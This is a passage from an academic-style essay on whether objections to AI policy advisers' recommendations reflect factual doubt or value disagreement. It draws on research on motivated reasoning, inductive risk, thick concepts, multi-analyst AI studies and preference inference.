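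Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment measuring people's moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after they read an essay arguing that it was inherently right or inherently wrong. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit. People who read that capital punishment was wrong came to see it as more immoral and to expect more executions of innocent people and less deterrence. The essay arguing that it was right had the opposite effects. This is much better evidence that values can change forecasts, though it concerns only one policy, and Liu and colleagues call for experiments on more issues.

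*Motivated Political Reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2022) provides some of that evidence, from a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans. In this study too, values influenced factual beliefs, and the influence depended on people's political leanings. Participants did not distort their beliefs when they had a financial incentive to do so. That is a reason to hesitate before attributing a taxpayer's doubts to financial self-interest, although the rewards in an online experiment are presumably small compared with a lifetime of tax.

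Ringel and colleagues use the word "factualization" for justifying moral judgements in terms that sound descriptive. They say people do this either by appealing to a general principle, such as that killing is always wrong, or by finding a balance of costs and benefits that favours the judgement. Only the cost-benefit argument looks like empirical doubt about a forecast. Friends and news sources with similar values then tend to reinforce the belief by repeating the same facts. Someone who has heard for years that needle exchanges fail may not feel that they chose to believe it.

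### When every argument points the same way

The political scientist Robert Jervis noticed something similar in debates about banning nuclear tests. Supporters of a ban usually believed that testing endangered health, would bring no major improvement in weapons and increased international tension. Opponents usually disagreed with all three claims. But the health risks of testing have nothing to do with its military value, so it is odd that people's views on the two go together. Jervis called this pattern "belief overkill".

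Some of this correlation between beliefs would exist without any bias. People who believe all three claims are more likely to support a ban, so supporters and opponents will differ on each claim on average. But if people judged the claims separately, many would hold mixed views, such as that testing is dangerous but militarily useful. Finding too few people with mixed views is a reason to suspect bias.

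In *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, Baron tested the idea with 171 people recruited online. Each saw 36 pairs of imaginary candidates who differed on one moral issue, such as abortion, and one other issue, such as inheritance tax. Participants said which candidate they preferred and which one each issue favoured. To keep one answer from echoing another on the same page, Baron measured people's views on each issue from their answers on the other pages. A one-point difference in someone's view of the moral issue shifted their judgement of the other issue by about 0.09 points on a five-point scale. A one-point difference in their view of the other issue shifted their judgement of the moral issue by only about 0.01 points.

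The effects were small, and many participants showed no sign of belief overkill. Participants were also judging whether a position counted in a candidate's favour, not predicting what a policy would do. The experiment therefore supports the view that people generally tend to see different considerations as favouring the same choice, but it gives only indirect evidence that their forecasts shift. Baron suggests that forecasts might shift when someone looks for reasons on one side, finds some, and then treats them as though they had come from an impartial search.

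### Doubting a problem because of its solution

A person may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this explanation in four studies. In one experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then considered a remedy. Among Republicans, 22 per cent believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' belief.

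Liberals showed a similar aversion on gun policy. When the proposed response to violent break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins occurred.

This design comes closer to an AI recommendation than the others, because the forecast stayed the same while the policy attached to it changed. If the effect is real, a ministry that publishes a forecast and a recommendation together may make people who dislike the policy less likely to believe the forecast. But the percentages come from small groups, because the experiments had between 120 and 188 participants, whom the researchers then divided by party and remedy.

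Later work partly supports solution aversion. In *Not My Pandemic*, an experiment with 438 Americans, conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the material emphasised government regulation. When it emphasised market solutions, liberals were less likely to support emergency authorisation of vaccines, a view about policy rather than a belief about risk. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, report four experiments in which liked and disliked solutions changed how important people thought an issue was. In those cases, a solution may affect people's priorities as well as their beliefs about the facts.

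However, a preregistered experiment with 4,000 American adults found no evidence that motivated reasoning drives climate change denial. Moral coherence does occur, but these experiments are too few and their results too mixed to support the claim that it explains most doubt about policy forecasts.

People on the left and the right both do this, possibly to different degrees. Liu and Ditto found a closer match between moral and factual beliefs among conservatives, and among people who held strong moral convictions or thought themselves well informed. Their paper describes the difference between conservatives and liberals as of "modest size", in a passage quoted by the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how group values affect beliefs about risk.

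Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone's values have influenced their beliefs. Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgements without making them more accurate. Some people will also not be embarrassed to learn of this influence. *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence did not support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime.

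### Forums that hear only factual objections

Psychology is part of the explanation, but institutions can also give people a reason to argue about facts. Suppose a ministry publishes its AI system's tax recommendation, with a form for the public to report errors in the model. Tom thinks the weight on average income should be 0.4, but the form has no place for that, so unless he stays silent, he has to look for an error to report.

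International trade law has put governments in a similar position. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires members to base restrictions on scientific principles and a risk assessment. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the European Union had stopped approving genetically modified crops. A WTO panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, but ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay and that bans in six member states were not based on proper risk assessments.

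Many Europeans did worry about safety. Others disliked the power that patents gave to seed companies, or wanted to protect a traditional kind of farming. Those reasons would have done little to satisfy the agreement, so governments had good reason to emphasise danger. In 2015 the EU changed its rules to let member states ban the cultivation of approved crops on grounds such as land use and agricultural policy, without having to show that the crops were dangerous. More than half of the member states used the new law within the year. This suggests that safety was not the only reason for the bans, though it doesn't prove that the states' earlier safety concerns were a pretext.

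Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that more research often fails to settle such disputes. Because nature is complicated, different disciplines can produce different sound findings, and each side can choose those that suit its values. For example, a plant geneticist studying genetically modified crops may focus on what a new gene does for the crop, while an ecologist may focus on what happens when the gene spreads. Sarewitz thought people should first bring the conflict of values into the open, then decide what research would help. AI could make the problem worse if it makes respectable forecasts cheap enough for every interest group to commission its own.

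The economist Robin Hanson suggests on the blog Overcoming Bias that people also have social reasons for mixing facts into arguments about values. In a pure clash of values, outsiders may see the two sides as equals and think it unfair for one to crush the other. If one side has its facts wrong, crushing it seems to be for everyone's good. Hanson calls this using facts "as a cover for values". It would help to explain why people resist prediction markets and experiments on political subjects, since they can't rely on either to give the answer they want. People might resist an accurate AI forecaster that nobody could adjust for the same reason.

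A reader's comment on the post adds that factual claims can signal loyalty to a group. Anyone can say they value equality, so a group may judge people's loyalty by what they say about a sensitive factual question, such as innate differences between the sexes. The comment also objects that Hanson's theory implies people should resist surveys of economists too, yet most seem quite happy with them. Hanson offers no data either way. If the signalling idea is right, some people who dispute an AI system's figures on immigration are mainly showing whose side they are on, and may have no settled view about how to weigh the policy's effects.

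### What a fair charge needs

Telling someone that their doubt is "really" about values is an easy way to avoid answering them. If the ministry says this to every critic, it won't learn from them if its forecast is wrong.

Accusing someone of disguising a value disagreement as factual doubt is fair only if there is evidence that their position would not change if the forecast they doubt were confirmed. They may have said so, perhaps in a survey that asked whether they would still oppose the policy if it were proven beneficial. They may also have made a specific prediction, seen it fail, and raised a different objection while opposing the policy just as firmly. A strong moral view is not enough evidence by itself, because someone can think drug use is wrong and doubt that needle exchanges prevent infections, yet be willing to support the exchanges if they work.

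The evidence has to cover every effect the person cares about, not just the one in the headline. If Tom's real doubt is about the estimate for the poorest fifth, and that estimate could change his mind, the charge is unfair. It is also unfair if he would hold out only because he distrusts the adviser or thinks Parliament should decide.

Even if someone is fairly accused of doubting a forecast because of their priorities, that does not settle whether the forecast is right. Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* describes a billionaire who would gain greatly if income tax were abolished and has become convinced that income tax is theft. The belief's convenience is a reason to suspect it, but does not refute the billionaire's argument.

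Suspecting a critic of bias can justify ignoring an objection, but not treating it as evidence for the forecast. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its forecast is about right. One critic objects to 90 per cent of wrong forecasts but only 30 per cent of right ones. If this critic objects, the chance that the forecast is right should fall to 0.7 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 44 per cent. Another critic objects to 90 per cent of right forecasts and 90 per cent of wrong ones. This critic's objection carries no information, so the chance should stay at 70 per cent.

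It is harder to tell which kind of critic one is facing. *A Bayesian Solution to Hallsson's Puzzle* describes a problem that Bjørn Hallsson identified. Disagreement from an intelligent, well-informed person is normally a reason to reconsider, but research links intelligence and knowledge with motivated reasoning, which is a reason to discount that person's view. The ministry can often avoid the puzzle by checking the critic's argument instead of the critic. If the motorists' consultant finds that the traffic model omits a bridge, the ministry can confirm this from the model, regardless of the motorists' views on free roads.

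Supporters' factual beliefs deserve the same scrutiny. In the capital punishment experiment, people who read that the practice was right came to expect more benefits from it. Someone who likes an AI system's priorities may accept its forecast too easily, and the ministry would be wrong to count that person as convinced by the evidence.

### Mistakes in the other direction

Sometimes a factual disagreement looks like a clash of values. Suppose an AI system recommends a cap on rents, and a landlord's daughter opposes it. She wants tenants to have cheap, secure homes as much as her neighbours do, but she expects the cap to make landlords sell up. Her neighbours conclude that she doesn't care about tenants, but she would support the cap if a trial showed that the number of homes to rent held steady.

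According to Ringel and colleagues, such misreadings arise because people often assume that their opponents have bad motives, instead of seeing them as people who want the same outcome and disagree about how to get it. In the American argument over illegal immigration, the right accuses the left of trying to gain voters, and the left accuses the right of racism. The Cultural Cognition Project claims more broadly that American liberals and conservatives largely agree that the law should prevent harm, but disagree about which behaviour causes it. It also holds that group values shape what people believe about harm, so a conflict between groups may underlie a dispute that looks factual at one level. The rent example is simpler because the daughter would change her mind if her prediction failed.

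In the other reverse case, which Robbins found among economists, an adviser presents values as findings. Suppose an AI system estimates that a new crop has a 1 in 200 chance of spreading its modified genes to wild plants within ten years, and reports that the crop is "safe". The estimate is a forecast, but calling the crop "safe" adds a judgement that this much risk is acceptable in return for a better harvest. A citizen who accepts the estimate but would tolerate only a 1 in 10,000 chance will probably reply that the crop isn't safe.

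The ministry may think the citizen is disputing the science, but the citizen has only used the adviser's word. If the report had given the estimate and the acceptable level of risk separately, the citizen could have objected to the acceptable level without disputing the estimate.

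## Whether factual and value judgements can be separated

The claim that Tom's objection comes from his weights, and not from the 3 per cent figure, assumes that we can separate a forecast from an objective. Many philosophers of science doubt that we can. If value judgements affect every part of a forecast, then doubting the forecast and disagreeing about the objective may be the same thing, and no method could sort objections into the two kinds.

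### How much evidence is enough

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that science cannot avoid ethics. The argument concerns what philosophers now call inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
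3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgements as scientists.

Rudner argued that someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand far more confidence in the result than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

Suppose a ministry wants to move housing benefit to a new system that pays people faster. Its AI adviser estimates a 90 per cent chance that the switch will go smoothly. If the switch fails, every payment will arrive a month late. May the ministry announce that the reform is safe?

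Two claimants would each gain 1 point from faster payments. One has savings and would lose 4 points if the money came late. The other has none, would probably be evicted, and would lose 19. Their expected gains are:

with savings: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5

without savings: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1.0

The claimant with savings can treat the reform as safe once the probability passes 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent, but for the claimant without savings the threshold is 19/(19 + 1), or 95 per cent. So the second claimant could accept the 90 per cent figure and still deny that the reform is safe, like the citizen who objected to the modified crop.

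Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step of Rudner's argument. A batch of polio vaccine might be reliable enough to give to a pet monkey but not to a child. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active virus" doesn't specify who will receive it, so no single decision to accept it could suit both the doctor and the vet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should state the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting it, and let each user decide. On this view, the ministry should publish "90 per cent" and drop the word "safe".

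Rudner had already answered that anyone who announces a probability of 90 per cent accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation.

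Rudner's answer matters less in the housing case than it might seem. Neither claimant would decide differently if the correct figure were 86 or 93 per cent. An error matters only if the correct figure is below 80 or above 95. An adviser who knows the claimants' thresholds can therefore work out how precise to be without judging whether those thresholds are reasonable.

### Choices that come before the probability

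A stronger reply is that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds such choices in how scientists select methods, sort data and interpret results. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, and looked for cancer. Pathologists have evaluated the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours in the same slides. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after their count.

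Dioxins look more dangerous if a pathologist classes every borderline growth as cancerous rather than harmless. Hiding the doses from the pathologist would not have fully solved this, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver. The choice of model also affected the estimated risk. The rats on the lowest dose showed no significant increase in cancer, which might mean that small amounts are harmless, but with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred rats. A regulator who receives only a final probability can't see these choices or the study's limits.

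Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replies that scientists need not make such choices on the public's behalf. They can give ranges, use several models, vary the standard of statistical significance, and state results conditionally, for example "if these growths are cancerous, then...". As an example to follow, Betz points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its report authors. The guidance lists six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, with a suggested kind of statement for each.

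Douglas had objected to this strategy in later work, arguing that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong and that deciding it is accurate enough is another moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic. At the extreme, they can admit that they don't know.

Betz is probably right that scientists can always find a claim that is weak enough, but such a claim may not be much use. If careful hedging turns "90 per cent" into "between 60 and 99 per cent", both claimants' thresholds fall inside that range, so neither knows what to do. The ministry will ask for something narrower, and whoever narrows the range has to decide which possibilities to leave out. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends a version of Rudner's conclusion on pragmatic grounds, including the form in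 which advisers must communicate their results.

Betz also points out that a choice the evidence leaves open isn't automatically a value judgement. A scientist who rolled a die to choose between two models would not obviously be endorsing any moral view. The philosopher Stephen John calls such choices "as-if" value-laden. A convention such as the 5 per cent significance level can favour one side as if someone had intended it to. People who lose out because of the convention have a complaint whether or not anyone chose it to favour the other side.

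Choices that each reflect the public's values can still distort advice when they are combined. In *Science-Based Policymaking*, Kurtulmuş imagines a coastal city deciding whether to improve its sea defences. The citizens want moderate caution, so each team of experts raises its best estimate by 20 per cent. Climate scientists report an 18 per cent chance of damaging sea-level rise instead of 15 per cent, and economists report damage of $150 million instead of $125 million. Together, these changes raise the expected damage by 44 per cent, from $18.75 million to $27 million. If the defences cost $22 million and would prevent all the damage, the extra caution would reverse the recommendation. A resident who called the forecast exaggerated would be right, even though each team had applied the caution the citizens wanted.

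### What cheap reanalysis changes

An AI adviser could avoid the sea-defence mistake by carrying both full distributions through the calculation and applying caution only at the end. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to find every uncertainty and test how much it matters, and an AI adviser could also ease this practical problem.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while a similar project with human research teams had taken about 27 person-years. The agents disagreed, often for reasons that were easy to find. When they tested how trading volume had changed, 95 per cent of the variation in their answers was due to whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares.

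Gao and Xiao then had agents list the defensible choices behind ten published studies and rerun each study under every combination that passed a validity check, for tens of dollars per paper. Depending on the paper, the main effect kept its published direction in 22 to 100 per cent of reruns. The papers mostly did not mention the choices that could overturn their conclusions. If such a tool had existed for the dioxin study, regulators could have seen the result under each pathologist's count instead of relying on a vote.

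This answers much of Douglas's objection when people know the rival choices, but it helps less with choices that nobody has listed. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reviews an experiment in which about a third of the 1,120 analytical choices recovered from AI analysts' work were missing from the researchers' fixed list. One of the missing decisions changed the conclusion. Agreement between AI analysts is not very reassuring either. Gao and Xiao's agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had. Reviewing one another's work hardly reduced the agents' disagreement. Seeing the top-rated reports did reduce it, largely because the agents imitated those reports.

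The person who writes the instructions also influences the results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, the experiment that *ForkSCOPE* reviews. Some instructions described the hypothesis as implausible, while others openly encouraged the analysts to hunt for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the second kind of instruction, depending on the dataset. Instructions still shifted the results among analyses that had passed an AI audit. A citizen's worry about who set up the ministry's system is therefore reasonable, and a full probability distribution from that system won't resolve it.

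Inductive risk also arises when a government decides whether to rely on the forecaster. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers a contest to predict people's life outcomes with machine learning, whose scores suggested that these outcomes are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is wrong, governments might pass up more effective and consistent policies. If they wrongly conclude that lives are highly predictable, they could waste public money and harm the people they meant to help. Better forecasts make either mistake less likely, but somebody still has to decide how good a forecast must be before a government relies on it.

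### Words that describe and judge

Betz acknowledges that hedging does not answer a different objection, which the American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Policy forecasts use words such as "poverty", "harm" and "safety", which express what philosophers call thick concepts because they both describe a situation and judge it. Calling a gas harmful, for example, gives a reason against releasing it. Putnam argued that nobody can separate the description from the judgement. To know which acts count as cruel, a person needs some grasp of what is wrong with cruelty. If the same is true of "harm", a forecast that a policy will reduce harm contains a value judgement, even if researchers measure the harm carefully.

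The usual reply is to stipulate a definition. If "poor" means living on less than 60 per cent of the median income, people who think poverty is a disgrace and people who think the poor deserve it can count the same households and get the same total. The stipulated term doesn't have to capture everything the ordinary word means.

That makes the counting neutral, but it does not settle which definition to use. Suppose a policy raises the median income from £30,000 to £33,000, so that the poverty line rises from £18,000 to £19,800. A household whose income rises from £18,500 to £19,500 now counts as poor, although it has £1,000 more. It would not count as poor if the line had stayed at £18,000. A minister and a critic could therefore agree about every household's income and still disagree about whether the policy increases poverty.

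The word "poverty" also keeps its ordinary meaning after researchers stipulate a definition, so readers take "poverty falls" as good news even if they have never seen that definition. A careful statistician could write "fewer households are below line L", but the public would then have to ask whether line L matters, a question the word "poverty" seemed to answer. Thoma concludes that value-free science is unworkable for many social indicators, unless researchers stop measuring things like poverty and wellbeing.

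The word "harm" raises the same problem in an example from Kurtulmuş. Policymakers have committed to closing factories that damage public health. Scientists have good evidence that the gas from one factory affects people's mental wellbeing, but they define health in a way that excludes this. In another version, they know the gas is harmful but report only chemicals that harm more than 0.1 per cent of the population. Either way, the factory stays open, even though every measurement may be correct. A neighbour who says "The report is wrong, that gas is harmful" may be disputing only the definition of health or the reporting threshold.

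An AI adviser could rerun its forecast with mental health included, with several cut-offs for harm, or with twenty different poverty lines. People would not have to agree on definitions before the analysis began, and some of their disagreements over definitions would turn out not to matter. If a reform reduced poverty under all twenty lines, the choice of line could not explain why anyone opposed it.

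Thoma describes public statistics that already work a little like this. New Zealand's government publishes a dashboard with twelve dimensions of wellbeing and doesn't combine them into one score. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the Better Life Index, which covers eleven dimensions and lets users set the weights, though with little guidance. In both cases somebody still had to choose the dimensions. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) proposes varying the decisions behind an AI's answers to open-ended questions, but acknowledges that which decisions to vary is less clear there than in statistics.

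A lack of data can limit the AI more than a lack of computing power. If nobody has surveyed the mental health of people near the factory, the AI can include mental health in its definition of harm but has little data with which to estimate the effect. Putnam's objection is therefore weakest where people can state their rival definitions and someone has measured everything those definitions cover. The objection still mostly holds for a group whose concern has never been measured.

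### Ends that change with their price

So far we have held the citizen's values fixed while varying the forecast, which the American philosopher John Dewey thought was often a mistake. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used a Charles Lamb story in which people discover roast pork when a house with pigs inside burns down. Afterwards, they burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey argued that this is ridiculous only because we don't value an end separately from what it takes to reach it. The contemporary philosopher Henry Richardson similarly objects that cost-benefit analysis takes people's preferences as given, when intelligent deliberation would often revise them.

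This is a problem for the thesis because identifying a value disagreement requires weights on outcomes that don't depend on the forecast. Many people begin with vague aims and make them definite only when they see the options and trade-offs. If a new forecast can change someone's aims, the question "Would you still object if you accepted the forecast?" may not have an answer yet.

Suppose a voter believes that nobody over 80 should have to leave home to receive care. An AI adviser predicts that this would take 40,000 more carers, many of them from hospitals, and would add five weeks to the wait for surgery. The voter thinks it over and decides that staying near one's friends is what really matters, so a good care home in the same neighbourhood would be fine.

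An economist might say that the voter's values never changed. The voter always cared about friendship and surgery, and has only learned how much of one must be given up for the other. Stevenson's child with the live coal is similar, since the child disliked pain all along. This is a good reply if the voter recognises the deeper aim as one they already had. It is less convincing if the original aim could have become definite in several ways. The same voter might have decided that staying at home was worth five extra weeks, and perhaps nothing in the earlier view ruled that out. In that case, the voter had no definite weights for friendship and surgery before working them out.

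But once the voter has seen the options and reached a view, a researcher can hold the forecast fixed and ask what the voter would choose. The answer describes the voter's current priorities, which may be different next year, but that may be enough to understand a current dispute. There is also little reason to expect further discussion to bring everyone to the same weights. Thoma observes that professional philosophers constantly exchange arguments and still disagree about what wellbeing is.

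AI helps least with this objection. It can show people the likely consequences of each version of an aim within minutes, which gives them more chances to reconsider. But even a complete probability distribution doesn't determine which version the voter should adopt. Whoever selects the options also influences the weights people form, and the experiments in which slanted chatbots shifted participants' budgets suggest that this influence could be large. An adviser that takes people's weights from an old survey avoids this influence, but it relies on answers they gave before they knew what they would have to give up.

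### Separating enough for one dispute

Langvatn and Holst (2026) observe in *Science advice for policy* that scientific advisory bodies routinely make value judgements. They propose making these judgements more legitimate with structured proportionality analysis, which courts use to assess whether a measure goes further than its aim justifies.

There is less agreement about how far advisers can separate values from findings. Kurtulmuş reports that John doubts people can easily identify the values in a scientific claim and replace them without losing knowledge. John would have policymakers consult many committees with different values and combine the advice themselves, as people listen to a banker about money and a doctor about health. Bschir and Lohse are sympathetic to this proposal in *On elephants and octopuses*, partly because it lets policymakers rank the values.

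Kurtulmuş objects that disciplines don't always make their values obvious and that their contributions can interact. In the sea-defence case, the economists' figure means little until someone multiplies it by the climate scientists' probability. Kurtulmuş would therefore have advisory bodies examine the values in the whole body of evidence. This is difficult, but sometimes possible without losing any knowledge. The city's advisers, for instance, could find and remove the excess caution.

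Complete separation would require a forecast that no value judgement had influenced at any stage. That may well be impossible, and even defenders of value-free science often ask for less. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, wants scientists to minimise, not exclude, the influence of such values when they accept or reject claims. *Inductive risk* states the ideal as avoiding significant value judgements "as much as possible". Putnam rejected an absolute division between facts and values, but thought a modest distinction was useful in some contexts.

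The thesis requires only that factual and value judgements can be separated well enough within a particular dispute. They can be if people can tell whether the dispute would continue under every change to the forecast that a reasonable critic might propose.

Nadia's and Tom's switching values for policy A's effect on average income were 1.75 and 5.5 per cent. Suppose the AI adviser reruns its analysis under 200 combinations of models, data and definitions, including those Tom's side prefers, and the effect ranges from 2.2 to 4.1 per cent while the other figures stay the same. Value judgements may have shaped all 200 results, but none would make Nadia or Tom change sides. Their disagreement must have another cause, most likely their weights, unless one of them distrusts the adviser or objects to the procedure. If the results ranged from 1 to 6 per cent instead, an unnoticed choice in the analysis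 might explain the whole dispute, and the ministry would need to find out which one.

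## What a refusal alone can show

The ministry could diagnose Nadia and Tom's dispute because it knew how much weight each of them gave to average income. Usually a ministry knows only that someone has rejected a recommendation, and it can't infer the reasons from that without assuming something about the person's beliefs or priorities.

Suppose an AI system recommends merging the emergency departments of two small hospitals. If the merger works, specialists will be on duty all night and more patients will survive. If it fails, longer ambulance journeys will cost lives. Let p be the probability that it works, b the value a resident puts on the benefit, and c the value the same resident puts on avoiding the harm. A resident who goes by expected value accepts the merger when

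pb > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(b + c)

This acceptance threshold is the switching value for a probability. The same formula gave 80 and 95 per cent for the two housing benefit claimants.

The AI estimates p at 0.8, and a resident called Ruth says no. She might weigh the harm and the benefit equally, which makes her threshold 0.5, and think the true probability is below 0.5. Or she might accept the 0.8 but count the harm as more than four times the benefit, which puts her threshold above 0.8. Her refusal fits both explanations equally well.

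### Why more refusals don't help

Watching Ruth respond to many recommendations might seem to solve the problem. To see why it doesn't, it helps to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A probability of 80 per cent is odds of 4. Suppose a resident multiplies the AI's odds by some factor k, which is 1 for someone who fully believes the AI and less than 1 for someone who thinks it too optimistic. If the AI's odds are O, the resident acts on kO, and accepts when kO is greater than c/b. In terms of the AI's own figure, the resident accepts when

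O > c/(bk)

The resident's choices depend on b, c and k only through this ratio. Ruth weighs harm and benefit equally but divides the AI's odds by eight. Sam accepts the AI's odds unchanged but counts the harm as eight times the benefit. The ratio is 8 for both, so both accept only when the AI's probability is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent. The table shows their expected values, with the benefit counted as 1.

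| AI's probability of success | Ruth's own probability | Expected value for Ruth | Expected value for Sam | Both residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | −0.33 | −0.80 | reject |
| 85% | 41% | −0.17 | −0.35 | reject |
| 90% | 53% | 0.06 | 0.10 | accept |
| 95% | 70% | 0.41 | 0.55 | accept |
| 99% | 93% | 0.85 | 0.91 | accept |

Ruth and Sam would give the same answers to a thousand such recommendations. So would a third resident who halves the AI's odds and counts the harm as four times the benefit. Changing the size of the policy wouldn't distinguish them either. If a larger merger would save twice as many lives, the benefit would double for all three, and their thresholds would fall together.

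A procedural objection can also produce the same threshold. Suppose a resident believes the AI and weighs harm and benefit equally, but counts letting a machine decide as a loss of 0.78, whatever happens. That resident accepts only above about 89 per cent. Unlike Ruth's and Sam's, this threshold depends on the size of the policy. If the benefit and the harm were both ten times larger and the procedural loss stayed the same, it would fall to about 54 per cent. But people may well object more to a machine deciding bigger questions, and then this difference would disappear as well.

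### Beliefs, wants and what choices leave open

Economists met this problem while trying to infer people's beliefs from their bets. The usual method assumes that a prize is worth the same to someone whatever happens. Suppose a resident will pay at most £40 for a ticket that pays £100 if the merger fails. If a pound is worth the same to her either way, she thinks failure is 40 per cent likely. But if the merger fails she will need taxis to a distant hospital, so a pound might then be worth twice as much to her. If so, she thinks failure is only 25 per cent likely. The ticket is then worth 0.25 × 2 × 100 = 50 to her, and the £40 she gives up is worth 40 × (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1) = 50.

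Economists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which it arrives. An observer can infer only the product of a state's probability and the prize's value in that state from a person's choices, and so can raise one and lower the other without contradicting anything the person does. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proved that one can derive both by adding to the usual axioms a requirement that the person's actual preferences be consistent with those they would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. In the hospital case, this means asking Ruth what she would choose if the merger had, say, a 50 per cent chance of working. Her doubts about the AI are irrelevant to that question, so her answer reflects her priorities.

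Even this doesn't fully determine her beliefs. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 system relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical distribution, and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer. A different system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. In the version in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the person has a second set of preferences, over lotteries that assign a chance to each combination of state and prize. The two sets must agree about any single state. The person's probabilities are then unique, leaving aside states in which they don't care which prize they get. All these solutions use preferences about imaginary situations, which a refusal doesn't reveal.

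Ruth and Sam act sensibly on their beliefs. Once we allow for errors of reasoning, even more explanations fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes every bias and false belief. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the behaviour regardless of the reward function. The result holds even if the observer can predict everything the person will do.

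Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle what Ruth wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that absurd explanations are among the simplest. Ruth might want nothing at all and reject mergers by reflex. She might want only to perform exactly the actions she performs, and be perfectly rational about it. Or she might want the opposite and always choose the worst way to get it. A programmer could build each of these explanations from a record of her behaviour with very little extra code. Reversing both her true wants and her planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the true one. These results assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the true explanation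 is more complicated than the absurd ones.

Even so, we often understand other people and agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as reasonable, which they did not get from observation alone. It is harder to rely on such assumptions in a political dispute. An official who takes Ruth's refusal as a sign that she misunderstands the evidence has assumed that she shares the AI's priorities, while a commentator who takes it as value disagreement has assumed that she believes the forecast. If 60 per cent of residents reject the merger, that figure does not support either interpretation.

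### Aims the algorithm was not given

Research on judges shows that extra assumptions can help us draw conclusions from people's decisions, and how much those conclusions depend on the assumptions. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime, and a judge decides what to do. In a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors warned of a problem they called omitted-payoff bias. If a judge cares about several outcomes and the algorithm predicts only one, comparing them on that one outcome makes the algorithm look better than it is by the judge's own standards. For example, a judge might release a risky defendant who would lose a job if jailed, and the comparison would treat this as a mistake. Their simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without jailing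 more people, but how much of that gain comes from correcting judges' errors depends on what the judges were trying to do.

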